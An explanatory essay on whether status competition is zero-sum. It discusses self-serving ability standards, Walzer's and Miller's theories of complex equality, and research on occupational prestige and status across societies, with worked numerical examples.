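The discussion ended with two conditions under which one might reasonably say that this sort of status isn't zero-sum. Status within a small circle must matter to its members as much as outside status would have if they had not belonged to the circle, and there must be no limit on how many such independent circles people can create.

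Both conditions are hard to meet. The prize-winning gardener may still mind being poor, in which case her prize only partly makes up for her low rank in wealth. Anyone can create a new circle by inventing a contest, but Yudkowsky's point about natural specializations suggests that only some contests would seem worth winning. The total can still be positive under weaker conditions, though. Mira and Tom needed only two contests, and each still minded losing one.

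### Training by one's own standard

People might come to excel at what they value simply by working at it. *A Model of Positive Self-Image in Subjective Assessments* (Santos-Pinto and Sobel, 2005) uses this idea to explain why so many people think they are better than average. In its main example, a driver in a crowded city thinks parking is an important part of driving well, while a driver in a cold climate thinks control on snow is. Each practises the skill they think is important and then judges other drivers by it.

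In the model, each person has a fixed amount of time or other resources to invest in several skills. People disagree about how much each skill adds to overall ability, and each invests to become as able as possible by their own standard. If everyone has the same resources, everyone ends up believing that nobody is better than they are. For example, Mira could have trained exactly as Tom did, but she chose to train differently because, by her standard, this would make her a better player. Tom therefore cannot be better than her by that standard, and the same reasoning applies to Tom's view of Mira.

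For example, suppose Mira and Tom can each train for ten hours a week. Mira rates a player as 2√*a* + √*e*, where *a* is the weekly hours spent on attack and *e* the hours spent on the endgame. Tom rates players as √*a* + 2√*e*. Because of the square roots, each extra hour on a skill adds less to the rating than the one before. By her own rating, Mira does best to spend eight hours on attack and two on the endgame. By his, Tom does best to do the reverse.

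| | Hours on attack | Hours on endgame | Rating by Mira | Rating by Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 8 | 2 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Tom | 2 | 8 | 5.7 | 7.1 |

Mira would still think herself the better player if Tom trained for 12 hours a week. If he kept dividing his time the same way, he would need about 15.6 hours before she thought him her equal. But she would rank a player who shared her standard and trained for 11 hours above herself.

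This explains why the result is weaker when people's resources differ. Everyone ranks themselves above people with fewer resources, and above some people with more who seem to have spent them on the wrong skills. So more than a tenth of people place themselves in the top tenth, and more than half in the top half. But someone with very little time to train may still rank low by her own standard. Santos-Pinto and Sobel show that, under their assumptions, wider inequality in resources reduces the average advantage people believe they have over others.

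Having more skills to choose from has the opposite effect. Suppose each person values exactly two skills, picked at random. If there are four skills in all, the chance that two people value none of the same skills is about 17 per cent. If there are ten, it is about 62 per cent. Two such people see no relevant ability in each other, so each feels superior, but neither admires the other.

The model also has limits. It assumes that people judge others by their own standard, but does not explain why. It gives people no advantage in qualities they cannot change, such as height among basketball players. People also often rate themselves below average at hard tasks, which the model needs to account for. Santos-Pinto and Sobel describe a study by the psychologist Justin Kruger in which students thought they were better than average at driving and using a computer mouse, but worse than average at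 chess and juggling. They suggest that easy tasks give people more room to improve. If so, a domain in which it is hard to improve would give people less comfort, even if they weighed its skills differently.

### Choosing a standard that flatters oneself

People may also do the reverse and decide that whatever they are already good at is important. David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg studied such self-serving definitions in experiments published in 1989. They asked participants to compare themselves with others on various traits. Some participants could define a trait using a list of six attributes, others had four or two, and a control group had no list. The fewer attributes participants had to choose from, the less they tended to rate themselves above average. Their ratings also fell when they had to use lists that other people had drawn up.

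Participants showed no discernible bias about their punctuality, a trait that leaves little room for personal definitions. They rated themselves more favourably on being sensitive, where they had more freedom to decide what counted. Later research fits this pattern. *On being better than average in values* reports that people's tendency to rate themselves above average is strongest for qualities that are subjective, abstract, moral, socially desirable or important to them.

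These experiments do not show whether people had trained to meet standards they already held or adopted standards that suited them. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995), in *A New Look at Motivated Inference*, found evidence that people do adopt standards that suit them. They told 32 students that they would take part in a role play about therapy. Half expected to play the therapist in front of the others, and half expected only to watch. All of them read about a successful therapist called Beth, who was tall, the youngest child in her family and a good student, among other things. The students then rated how much each characteristic had contributed to her success.

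The students who expected to play the therapist were more inclined than the observers to think that the characteristics they shared with Beth were the important ones. Roles were assigned at random, so training cannot explain the difference. In another experiment by the same researchers, students who had just failed an intellectual test favoured their own attributes when they judged what makes a marriage succeed, while students who had passed did not. Thirty-two students is a small sample, but both results suggest that people adjust their standards when their self-esteem is threatened.

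Such adjustments make it easier for everyone to rank highly in their own eyes, but people might not keep these standards if they understood why they had adopted them. If the gardener learned that she values gardening only because she is bad at chess, she might no longer find gardening consoling.

### High rank in one's own eyes and in other people's

In one survey that Dunning and colleagues cite, 94 per cent of college professors said that they did above-average work. This cannot be true on a single scale if "average" means the median. But Dunning and colleagues point out that it could be true if professors define good work differently, since each can be above average by his or her own definition. The problem, in the researchers' view, is that people commonly judge others by their own definitions. A professor who defines good work as brilliant lecturing will think less of a colleague who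 spends her time in the laboratory.

People seem to know that others don't fully share their standards. In the first of four experiments in *I am a better driver than you think* (Roy and Liersch, 2013), 88 students in San Diego estimated that they could outdrive 70 per cent of other people, on average, but expected others to put the figure at 65. They also ranked seven driving skills by importance, once by their own standards and once as they thought others would. The two rankings differed, and the students rated themselves more highly on the skills they themselves thought important.

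In a later experiment, some students had to use a description of good driving from the US National Safety Council both to rate themselves and to predict how others would rate them. The gap between the two ratings shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3, which was no longer statistically significant. Other students read the same description but were not told to use it, and their gap remained at 5.0 points, so knowing about another standard was not enough to make them give up their own.

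Those who used the shared description still put themselves at 69 per cent on average, so differing standards explain only part of their confidence. Roy and Liersch did not measure how well anyone drove, and they asked students to guess what others thought of them instead of asking the others. Still, the result shows that people distinguish between being good by their own standard and being thought good by others.

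People seem less ready to accept that others may be good in their own ways. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* describes a typical person, Jane, who thinks very highly of her own morality, partly because "moral" can mean many things. Most other people could be just as moral by their own standards for the same reason, but she overlooks this and thinks much less of them.

Everyone can rank first by their own weighting, at least if each person excels at something they value. It is harder for everyone to rank first in the eyes of others as well. If each of the twenty members of a chess club votes for one best player, there are twenty votes. That is enough for everyone to get either their own vote or one from another member, but for everyone to get both, the club would need forty.

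Many more people can be satisfied if they want something more modest, such as a place in the top tenth. In a town of 1,000, each resident can put 100 people on a list of the top tenth. If everyone uses the same weighting, the same 100 people are on every list and the other 900 are on none. If people's weightings differ enough, every resident could be on 100 lists. The lists have 100,000 places in total in both cases, but different weightings spread those places among more people.

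This would satisfy residents who wanted only some of their neighbours to rank them highly. It would not satisfy those who wanted most of the town to do so, since at most 199 people can be on more than half of the lists. Having a weighting that nobody else shared would not help either, because people need enough agreement to find admirers. But those who share their weighting are often also their rivals.

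Nozick wants people to be able to reach a favourable opinion of themselves that is "nonidiosyncratic", because some others also value what they do well. He does not recommend that each person invent a private standard. He also doubts that a central campaign could bring this about. If a government campaign to convince people that wealth was unimportant won wide support, people might start to rank one another by how much they contributed to it.

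Friedman likewise thinks that an objective system for ranking people that everyone accepts is the last thing a society should want. He expects that if one arose, people seeking status would soon undermine it by forming groups with their own rankings. This would work only if they cared more about their new rankings than about the one everyone else still used.

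## Separate spheres of distribution

The best gardener in town may take less comfort in her prize if her rich neighbour can buy a council seat, a place for his daughter at the best school and a hospital wing with his name on it. The political theorist Michael Walzer wanted to stop people from turning wealth into other kinds of rank like this. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he accepted that people would be unequal in wealth, office and fame, but argued that they could still live as equals if success in one did not bring success in the others.

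### A standard for each good

A *sphere* is an area of social life, such as office, money or education, with its own standard for distributing its goods. Walzer thought a society's understanding of a good shows who should get it. For example, people value medical care because it relieves sickness, so it should go to the sick. As Knoll (2019) explains in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, Walzer would give offices to people qualified for them, public honours to those who deserve them, and places in higher education to those with interest and ability.

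A good reason in one sphere can be a bad reason in another. Love is the right reason to marry someone, but an official who gives his wife a job because he loves her is guilty of nepotism. Standards can also differ between societies, because goods mean different things in different places. In *Walzer and Justice*, Reiner (2025) repeats Walzer's example of bread, which may be basic food, the body of Christ or a way of welcoming guests.

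Walzer's book discusses eleven kinds of good, including money, free time, love and divine grace. Not all of them give people a rank. For example, the patient who receives the most medical care does not rank above other patients.

Recognition is the sphere closest to the desire for status. Walzer thought that everyone should have a minimum of respect and equal standing as a citizen. Beyond that, he thought honours had to be unequal, because admiration loses its meaning if everyone gets the same amount. He believed John Rawls deserved the honours he won for *A Theory of Justice*, even if Rawls owed his intelligence to luck. Walzer wanted people to earn honours rather than inherit or buy them, but he did not expect there to be enough for everyone.

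### Monopoly, dominance and blocked exchanges

A group has a *monopoly* on a good if it keeps the good from all its rivals. A good is *dominant* if the people who have it can use it to get many other goods. A few brilliant violinists may monopolise the solo parts in a city's concerts, but this doesn't get them better doctors or seats in parliament. Money is dominant wherever it can buy all of these.

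Many egalitarians attack monopoly by trying to give everyone the same amount of money, which Walzer calls *simple equality*. He thinks it would not last. The philosopher Richard Arneson illustrates the problem with three people who start with equal sums. One spends everything on cotton candy, which leaves the seller with more than the others. The state would have to keep stepping in to restore equality, and Walzer fears that a state powerful enough to do so would attract people who wanted that power for themselves.

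Walzer therefore attacked dominance. Under his alternative, *complex equality*, nobody receives one good merely because they have another. Suppose Ana defeats Ben in an election. They are unequal in politics, but Walzer would not call them unequal in general as long as Ana's office doesn't get her better medical care, better schools for her children or better business opportunities.

*Blocked exchanges* are trades that law or custom forbids in order to keep the spheres apart. People may buy sailboats, for example, but not votes, jury verdicts or university places.

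Blocking an exchange reduces what a high rank in wealth can get someone, though everyone's rank stays the same and the town still has one richest resident. Someone who wanted to be rich in order to influence the council has less reason to compete once influence is no longer for sale, and those who lose the competition for money lose less. Someone who simply wants to be richer than everyone else still has a desire that conflicts with other people's. People would also still compete for houses by the sea, since those would still be for sale.

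### Miller's argument for equal status

In an essay called "Complex Equality" (1995), the political theorist David Miller argued that separate spheres could give people equal status even though every sphere was unequal. His argument has five steps:

1. A society distributes different goods by different standards, and people cannot turn success in one sphere into success in another.
2. Different people therefore do well in different spheres.
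3. No sphere is so important that people judge one another by it alone, and they have no agreed way of adding several rankings into one.
4. So nobody can pick out an all-round winner.
5. Since nobody stands above anyone else overall, people can deal with one another as equals, and their shared status as citizens matters more than their unequal positions in particular spheres.

Miller describes this kind of equality as a by-product of many unequal distributions that offset one another. It concerns how people treat each other, not whether they have the same amount of something. In *Complex Equality as an Approach to Relational Equality*, a master's thesis defending the idea, Takahashi discusses Miller's example of condescension. A condescending person claims a higher status than he is entitled to, and people regard this as a vice, which suggests that they care about equal status for its own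 sake.

Consider four people in a small town, with these places in three spheres:

| | Office | Money | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Ben | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Ruth | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Lena | 4th | 4th | 4th |

Ana, Ben and Ruth each come first in one sphere. Counting spheres doesn't rank them, because Ana is ahead of Ben in two, Ben is ahead of Ruth in two, and Ruth is ahead of Ana in two. Adding up their places doesn't rank them either, because each person's places add up to six.

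But suppose the whole town counts money double. Ben then has seven points, Ruth eight and Ana nine, so Ben comes first because the lowest total is best. Miller's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the third step. The three have no overall order only while the town has not agreed how much each sphere counts.

Lena comes last whatever weights the town chooses. She is worse off than the others in every sphere, so nothing offsets her low places.

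### How often one person is ahead in everything

How common cases like Lena's are depends on the number of spheres and on how closely success in one goes with success in another. Suppose first that the spheres are independent and there are no ties. If there are *d* spheres, the chance that one particular person is ahead of another in all of them is (1/2)ᵈ. The other person has the same chance, so the chance that either is ahead in everything is

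2 × (1/2)ᵈ

This is 25 per cent for three spheres and about 6 per cent for five.

Correlation makes such cases more common. Take the earlier model, in which each person has one general ability and a separate special ability for each domain, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two domains. Ruth is ahead of Lena everywhere if her lead in general ability is larger than each of Lena's leads in special ability, counting a deficit as a negative lead. These *d* + 1 leads are independent and drawn from the same distribution, so Ruth's is the largest with probability 1/(*d* + 1). Lena has the same chance of being ahead of Ruth everywhere, so the probability that one of them is ahead everywhere is 2/(*d* + 1), or 50 per cent for three spheres and 33 per cent for five.

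The last column of the table covers a whole town of 1,000 residents instead of a pair. It gives the average number of residents who would have no single person ahead of them in every sphere.

| Number of spheres | One of two people is ahead in all: independent spheres | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 | Residents with nobody ahead of them in all (independent spheres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
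| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 7 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 69% | 29 |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 58% | 157 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 46% | 765 |

With three independent spheres, most pairs of residents have no overall order, since each person is ahead of the other in at least one sphere. Yet nearly everyone has somebody ahead of them in all three. A person exactly in the middle of each sphere has about an eighth of the town, or 125 people, ahead of her in all three. The town has 499,500 pairs of residents, so it would need 20 independent spheres to bring the expected number of pairs with one person ahead in everything below one.

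Miller replies that equal status is possible even if one individual outranks another in every sphere, because people judge status by comparing individuals or groups with society as a whole. In Takahashi's example, a man comes to regard a woman as inferior when they live in a society where women in general do worse than men, not merely because she has done worse than he has. Miller therefore asks only that no social group outrank another in all the spheres, or in many of the important ones.

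This makes individual bad luck less of a threat to equal status. But a disadvantage shared by a large group does not average out across its members as luck does. If one group has slightly worse schools, and schooling helps in every sphere, that group may be behind in all of them. Miller's answer is also little help to people who compare themselves with particular individuals. Lena may belong to a group that does well and still mind that Ana, Ben and Ruth are all ahead of her in everything.

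### Could the same people win everywhere?

Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, objects that a society could fully satisfy Walzer's definition of complex equality even if the same people came first in every sphere and the gap between the top and bottom of each sphere were enormous. Without any forbidden exchange, the same people might get the offices because they are the best qualified, the honours because they are the most deserving, and the money because they are the most successful traders.

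In *Spheres of Justice*, Walzer expected many small inequalities, with different groups holding "local monopolies". Arneson finds no argument that the inequalities would be small, and points out that the market, left to its own standard, can be expected to produce large ones. Keeping money out of politics may stop a billionaire from buying an election, but it does not reduce his wealth.

Walzer also conceded that if the same people won in every sphere, society would be inegalitarian, but said this would suggest that "a society of equals was not a lively possibility". Arneson replies that if a society with complex equality can be inegalitarian, Walzer must be judging it by some other kind of equality. At best, separate spheres are a means to that other equality, and they may fail to produce it.

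Whether separate spheres would produce equality depends on how far the traits that bring success in one sphere also bring success in others. Walzer thought that human talents were too varied for the same people to win everywhere. Reiner quotes his list, which includes intelligence, physical strength, artistic creativity, leadership, memory and the ability to express compassion. If the same people had all these talents, equality would be impossible, but Walzer thought it worth making a "democratic wager" that they do not.

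But listing many talents does not show that they are independent. Takahashi points out that an ambitious person who wins political office may also try harder than others to get good medical care, good schools and business opportunities. Such a person would do well in many spheres without using the office to get the other goods. Ambition has the same effect here as general ability has in the model, and blocking exchanges between spheres does not reduce it.

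Walzer could still be partly right. He needs only for most pairs of people to each be ahead of the other in something. Even if the correlation between people's ranks in different spheres is 0.5, five spheres are enough for this to be true of two-thirds of pairs. But people who are already doing badly are the most likely to be behind in every sphere.

Following each sphere's own standard can make things worse for people who rank low in every sphere. Arneson's example is affirmative action in the United States, which gives members of underrepresented minorities some university places and jobs that would otherwise go to applicants judged better qualified. He assumes this makes wealth and income more equal. But many Americans believe these places and jobs should go to the most qualified, so the policy conflicts with the accepted standard in both education and employment. A society that kept strictly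 to that standard would lose one way to prevent the same groups from ranking last everywhere.

Walzer answered Arneson in 1995. According to Knoll, he insisted that complex equality was a version of equality and that people would be "in fact more equal" by some measure. He said the difference would show in a radical decline in some people's dominance over others. Knoll concludes that Walzer really wanted to equalise freedom from domination. This conclusion fits Walzer's hope, in the preface to *Spheres of Justice*, for a society with "no more bowing and scraping".

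It would also make complex equality compatible with large differences in rank, as long as those at the top could not control those at the bottom. Arneson doubts that separate spheres achieve even this. A boss may have no authority outside the factory, and a preacher none outside the church, yet each can be a tyrant inside. Under feudalism, people accepted ideas of honour by which lords were right to dominate their serfs. Separation limits where a person has power, which helps people who can spend most of their lives elsewhere, but it doesn't protect a worker at work.

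### Who keeps the spheres apart

Walzer hoped that ordinary people would defend the boundaries of their own spheres without much help from the state. Doctors, for instance, might refuse to let rich patients jump the queue. Arneson thinks that the state would have to settle many disputes, because spheres overlap. Health care is both something people buy and something they need, and who should get it depends on which of these takes priority.

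*The Adjudicating Citizen* (1999) treats such overlaps as a reason to revise Walzer's theory. Using the examples of medical care and social security, it argues that separate spheres alone cannot explain complex equality, and that citizens have to settle the boundaries between spheres in order to achieve it. On this view, citizens could object to a boundary because it let the same people win too often, an objection that Walzer's rule about the meaning of each good does not clearly allow.

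Knoll notes that Walzer relied on political power to enforce the boundaries between the spheres, but never explained how to stop office-holders from interfering in them. If Ana's government decides what money can buy, she can affect the value of Ben's wealth, while Ben has no similar power over her office. Politics might then matter more than all the other spheres.

### Adding up the ranks anyway

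Even if nobody could convert one good into another, people might still combine the rankings in their heads. Miller considered one version of this worry, that a sphere such as income might become so prominent that people judged one another's status by it alone. He replied that there was no conclusive evidence that this had happened, and that status differences had usually arisen because advantages in several spheres went together. He also thought that it was not inevitable for one sphere to become so important, and that societies should look for ways to prevent it.

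This reply deals with a single dominant ranking better than with a rough total. The town can give some weight to all three spheres and still rank Ben first. Katja Grace's rhubarb-pie baker, who may feel important but less so than the president, seems to make this kind of comparison across very different fields. People can do this without a precise formula, as long as they roughly agree that being president counts for more than baking.

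If people use different weights, as Nozick hoped, the town has many private overall rankings but no shared one. In Miller's ideal, people do not rank one another overall, so Ana would not think of herself as above Ruth, even privately.

### What happens to the desire for rank

Separate spheres can help people who want to rank highly in at least one thing they value. If the rich can no longer buy council seats and honours, other people can win them. Blocked exchanges may spread high places among more people, though they do not create more of them. As in the earlier calculation, more people reach the top tenth of at least one ranking when the rankings are less correlated. Blocked exchanges would probably remove only part of the correlation, because ambition and general ability would still help people in many spheres.

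Complex equality also suits people who do not want anyone to stand above them overall. Everyone can have this at once, just as all twenty members of a chess club could if they agreed to abandon their ranking. Unlike abandoning the ranking, separate spheres still let people try to be the best at something. But a person can have almost no one above her overall without ranking highly in anything. In a town of 1,000 with ten independent spheres, a person exactly in the middle of each would have on average only about one person ahead of her in all ten.

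Miller's ideal society has no overall ranking, so it cannot satisfy someone who wants high overall standing. If Ana and Ben each want to be the town's leading citizen, separate spheres remove the position they are competing for. They may live together more peacefully as a result, and may even come to prefer the arrangement, but neither desire is satisfied as long as they still want to be first overall. Plural domains of esteem, by contrast, are meant to give more people a high rank that they value. Friedman's student actors and politicians, for example, could each feel that they were at the top.

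## Why separate scales tend to merge

Mira may be the town's best chess player and Ruth its best gardener. Both can enjoy being first only while other people keep the two scales separate, and people often don't. Someone who does well at one thing may get credit for unrelated abilities, or may use the success to gain other advantages. People also rank the activities themselves, so the best gardener may count for less than an average surgeon. Walzer wanted to stop money from buying everything else, but scales can merge even when nobody buys anything.

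### Credit for unrelated abilities

The sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues studied how people who have just met decide whom to listen to. According to their *status characteristics theory*, members of a group with a shared task try to guess who will be good at it. If they have little evidence, they use whatever differences they can see, such as occupation, education, sex or race. They expect more from those who rank higher on these, unless they are shown that the difference is irrelevant.

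In the standard experiment, two people who cannot see each other judge whether black or white covers more of each pattern in a series. The patterns are made of black and white rectangles, and the two areas are almost equal, so the participants are mostly guessing. Each person makes a first choice, is told what the other chose, and then makes a final choice. The experimenters control what each person is told, so that the partner seems to disagree most of the time. They also tell some participants that their partner is better educated than they are, and others that their partner is less educated. Participants who think their partner is better educated change their answers more often, although education has no obvious connection with judging rectangles.

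The theory also covers people who rank high in some respects and low in others. In a version from 1977, observers combine everything they know about a person into one expectation:

*E* = [1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…] − [1 − (1 − *g*₁)(1 − *g*₂)…]

Each *f* is the strength, between 0 and 1, of a quality in which the person ranks high, and each *g* is the strength of one in which the person ranks low. Suppose wealth has a strength of 0.4, education 0.3 and gardening 0.2. Ben is rich and well educated but a poor gardener, so his total is (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) − 0.2 = 0.38. Ruth is a good gardener but poor, so her total is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. If the town discusses its roads, people will expect better ideas from Ben than from Ruth.

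If this is right, people routinely combine several rankings into one, as Miller hoped they would not. Ridgeway, in *Status*, says such rankings give some people a larger advantage in perceived competence than they would otherwise have. Ben may then get chances to speak, lead and learn that Ruth does not, and in time actually become better at more things.

Low status can also affect how well people perform. Ridgeway and Markus (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, describe a study of Black footballers in Europe before and during the pandemic. The players whom spectators had abused most often performed 10 per cent better once the stadiums were empty. They also describe a study in which Asian women did worse on a mathematics test when reminded of their sex than when reminded of their ethnicity. Attempts to repeat experiments like the second have had mixed results, and the footballers may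 simply have played better without the abuse.

The participants in the standard experiment are strangers who know nothing else about each other. Colleagues who have worked together for years know who is good at what, so unrelated achievements should influence them less. Credit for unrelated abilities probably matters most in job interviews and other first meetings.

### Exchanging one advantage for another

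People can also use one advantage to acquire another. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called such advantages forms of *capital*. Economic capital is money and property. Cultural capital includes knowledge, manners and taste, possessions such as paintings, and educational qualifications. Social capital consists of the connections a person can draw on.

A family can turn one form of advantage into another over a generation. Rich parents have time to read to their daughter and can pay for music lessons. She does well at school, gets into a good university and makes friends there whose parents run companies. One of those parents offers her a job, and she ends up with money of her own. Nobody has sold a university place, so a law against selling them would not prevent this.

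Such exchanges take time and can fail. The daughter may do badly in her exams, or the friends may forget her. The exchanges are also hard to recognise, because a dinner invitation looks like friendship and a good degree looks like talent. Bourdieu thought this made inherited advantages seem fair.

He thought that people compete over the rate of exchange as well as the capital itself. Those who have mainly education want it to count for more, and those who have mainly money want the same for money. If a government decides that senior officials must have a degree, degrees immediately become more valuable.

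Bourdieu's account raises a difficulty for Nozick's hope that a society would have no common weighting of different qualities. People have reasons to make their own weighting the common one. A professor gains more if the whole town respects learning than if only other professors do, and a business owner gains more if the whole town respects wealth. The two groups may keep disagreeing because neither wins, even though both are trying to end the disagreement.

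A Swedish survey partly supports Bourdieu's division. In *Social status qualifiers*, people's answers about what mattered for a man's or a woman's social status fell into three groups, which correspond only loosely to his three forms of capital. The most important group mixed economic advantages with occupation, education, housing, neighbourhood, and possessions such as boats and summer houses. People who thought one of these mattered tended to think the others did too. This shows that Swedes see money and education as parts of one kind of status, but it doesn't show how often the same people have both.

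People can convert one kind of advantage into another even without banks or universities. According to *The dynamics of men's cooperation and social status in a small-scale society*, status in chiefdoms and in societies led by "Big Men" often depended on giving lavish feasts or gifts. These displayed the host's wealth, put the guests in his debt and exposed rivals who could not match him. Connections can also be converted into status. *Cooperation with high status individuals may increase one's own status*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, reports research in an Amazonian community suggesting that people may gain status by cooperating with those who already have it.

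### Ranking the groups themselves

Even if gardeners gain nothing outside gardening, people still have opinions about how much gardening matters. Sociologists sometimes include these opinions in their measures of status. Accominotti (2024) explains in *Status Inequality and Status Hierarchies* that they often give more weight to deference from people who receive a lot of it themselves.

For example, suppose each admirer adds 1 to a person's status, plus a tenth of the admirer's own status. Ruth has ten admirers in the gardening club, each with a status of 2, so her status is 10 × 1.2 = 12. A surgeon also has ten admirers, each with a status of 20, so her status is 10 × 3 = 30. Ruth would need 25 such admirers to match the surgeon. On this measure, two people can be first in groups of the same size and still have very different status.

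Members of low-ranked groups sometimes respond by changing what earns status. W. David Marx's *Status and Culture* (2022) explains much of art and fashion this way, according to Noahpinion's *Book review*. Working-class teenagers whom the middle class regards as losers might create punk, with its own music, clothes and haircuts. In their own circle, a mohawk earns respect and their middle-class critics rank last.

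But outsiders soon take an interest. Artists borrow from punk and win praise from critics. Some rich people adopt a tamer version to distinguish themselves from other rich people. Punk then no longer sets the teenagers apart, so they have to invent something else. The new scale stays separate only for a while, and outsiders with more status may gain the most from it.

Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, doubts that status explains this much of culture. Emily Dickinson wrote 1,800 poems and published only ten, and Marx himself makes music in his basement for fun. People who enjoy an activity for its own sake lose little when outsiders look down on it, but they also aren't seeking high rank through it.

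### How far people agree about occupations

Researchers have studied the ranking of occupations more than that of any other activity. Surveys usually ask people to place job titles on a ladder of social standing, and researchers convert the answers to scores from 0 to 100. In an American survey from 1989, lawyers scored 75, farm owners 53 and janitors 22. Someone may rank first among janitors and still have an occupation that most people place near the bottom.

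These rankings are similar across much of the world. The sociologist Donald Treiman collected 85 studies from 60 countries and other societies. Nakao reports in *Occupational Prestige* that the American scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with those of the other 59, ranging from 0.54 for Zaire to 0.98 for Canada. Treiman thought that industrial societies organise and reward work in similar ways. Within the United States, scores from the mid-1960s and from 1989 had a correlation of 0.96.

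Different ways of ranking jobs also give much the same order. In 1964, researchers asked Americans to rate occupations on nine qualities, such as income, independence and how interesting the work was. Ratings on eight of the nine correlated above 0.9 with general social standing. Respected jobs may really be better in most ways, or people may assume that a respected job is also interesting. Either way, jobs offer few separate scales to choose from. Education and income together account for about 80 per cent of the differences in prestige between jobs.

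The prestige order of occupations can change, though. *Is the “Treiman constant” actually constant?* (Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga, 2025) compared Spanish surveys from 1991 and 2013. Politicians, managers and business professionals lost prestige, perhaps because many people blamed them for the financial crisis. Nurses, carers, firefighters and some manual workers gained it. The rank correlation between the two years was 0.73 for 66 broad groups of occupations but 0.56 for 207 narrower ones. The surveys asked respondents what they believed society thought of each job, so the change may be more in those beliefs than in respondents' own opinions.

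These scores are averages, and averages hide a lot of disagreement. Henss (2025), in *A Somewhat Different Perspective on Occupational Prestige Ratings*, analysed German surveys from the 1990s and found an average correlation of 0.60 between any two people's ratings. With that much agreement between individuals, the average ratings of two random groups of 100 people would have a correlation of

(100 × 0.6) / (1 + 99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.99

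Even if any two people's answers correlated at only 0.2, the two surveys' averages would correlate at 0.96. Near-perfect agreement between surveys therefore does not show that individuals agree closely.

The table shows how often, given these correlations, two rankings would agree on which of two randomly chosen jobs is higher, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. Unrelated rankings would agree 50 per cent of the time.

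| Rankings compared | Correlation | Agreement on which of two jobs ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.98 | 94% |
| United States in the mid-1960s and in 1989 | 0.96 | 91% |
| United States and the average other society | 0.84 | 82% |
| Spain in 1991 and 2013, 66 broad groups | 0.73 | 77% |
| Two individual Germans | 0.60 | 70% |
| Spain in 1991 and 2013, 207 narrower groups | 0.56 | 69% |
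| United States and Zaire | 0.54 | 68% |

Two Germans would thus disagree on three in ten pairs of jobs. That leaves room for private weightings of the kind Nozick wanted, but much less than if people ranked jobs independently. Such disagreement also doesn't guarantee that esteem is widely spread. Accominotti distinguishes the ranking each person has in mind from the total esteem each person receives. In the arts and sciences, a tiny number of people often receive most of the esteem, and differences in ability seldom seem large enough to explain this.

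Disagreement also gives people at the bottom less support than it might seem to. Lynn, Shi and Kiley (2024), in *Intersectional Group Agreement on the Occupational Order*, compared the job rankings of Americans grouped by race, sex and education. They measured agreement within each group on an index where 0 means no more agreement than random answers would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Groups scored from about 0 to 0.5. At 0.5, two members placed the same job about one and a half rungs apart on a nine-rung ladder.

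Highly educated White men and women agreed most about how to rank jobs, both within and between the two groups. Less advantaged groups agreed less, but they did not share a rival ranking. A janitor may have some neighbours who think highly of his job, but no large group consistently ranks it above being a lawyer. Lynn and colleagues argue that this lack of a shared alternative leaves the privileged groups' ranking unchallenged.

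### Fourteen countries and a Bolivian village

People also largely agree about which personal qualities deserve respect. In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020), 2,751 people in 14 countries rated how much each of 240 traits, actions and events would raise or lower a man's or a woman's status, on a scale from −4 to +4. Separate groups of Americans judged what each item showed about a person's ability and willingness to help or harm others.

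Durkee and colleagues compared all these sets of ratings, of status in each country and of helping and harming. Every correlation was positive, with an average of 0.82 and a range from 0.37 to 0.98. The four judgements about helping and harming explained 90 per cent of the variation in status ratings. Once the researchers allowed for how helpful an item made someone seem, the ability to harm others added only a little to men's status and had no reliable effect on women's. *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies* (Cheng, Tracy and Henrich, 2021) disputes the conclusion that dominance matters so little.

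Some qualities, such as intelligence and honesty, raised status everywhere, according to UT Austin's *Social Status Helped and Hindered by the Same Behaviors and Traits Worldwide*. The effects of others varied by country. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that practising witchcraft damaged a person's status in Zimbabwe and Eritrea but made almost no difference in Estonia, Russia or the United States. A good sense of humour helped a great deal in Poland and only slightly in Eritrea.

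Most of the participants were students, who may be more alike across countries than other people are. But if people everywhere respect whatever seems useful to others, they have a common standard for comparing very different achievements. They can ask whether a chess champion or a surgeon does more good, and most will probably choose the surgeon. The ratings don't show whether the same people have all the admired qualities, since one person may be clever and another generous.

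In *The multiple dimensions of male social status in an Amazonian society*, von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan (2008) measured men's status in a village of about 300 Tsimane, who live by farming, fishing and hunting in lowland Bolivia. Twenty-nine men ranked photographs of their neighbours, eight at a time, by how well each man fought, how often he got his way in a group, how much influence he had in the community and how much respect he enjoyed. Eight others ranked each of the village's 57 men. The table shows the correlations.

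| | Getting his way | Influence | Respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Getting his way | | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Influence | | | 0.65 |

The average correlation is 0.53, close to the 0.5 that left many more people without a high place in the earlier calculation. The village has little inherited wealth and no large organisations, so the rankings can overlap even without the institutions Bourdieu described.

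Allies seem to be one reason separate scales tend to merge. The number of allies a man had explained 78 per cent of the variation in influence, 43 per cent in respect, 40 per cent in fighting and 28 per cent in getting his way. The effect may also run the other way, with successful men attracting allies. Villagers who liked a man may have ranked him highly on everything, which would make the scales look more similar than they were.

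Still, influence and respect had partly different sources. Men who spoke Spanish, could read and earned wages had more influence, even allowing for other differences, but no more respect. Good hunters and food producers were more respected but had no more influence. Less educated men often resented the influence of neighbours who knew their way around the market town. So, at least here, a man could rank high on a scale that people valued without gaining influence.

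Status from different sources can also add up. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an overview of research among the Tsimane, treats respect and influence together as prestige. It traces men's prestige to leadership, public speaking, hunting and the newer skills needed in town. A man who hunts well and speaks good Spanish can gain prestige from both skills.

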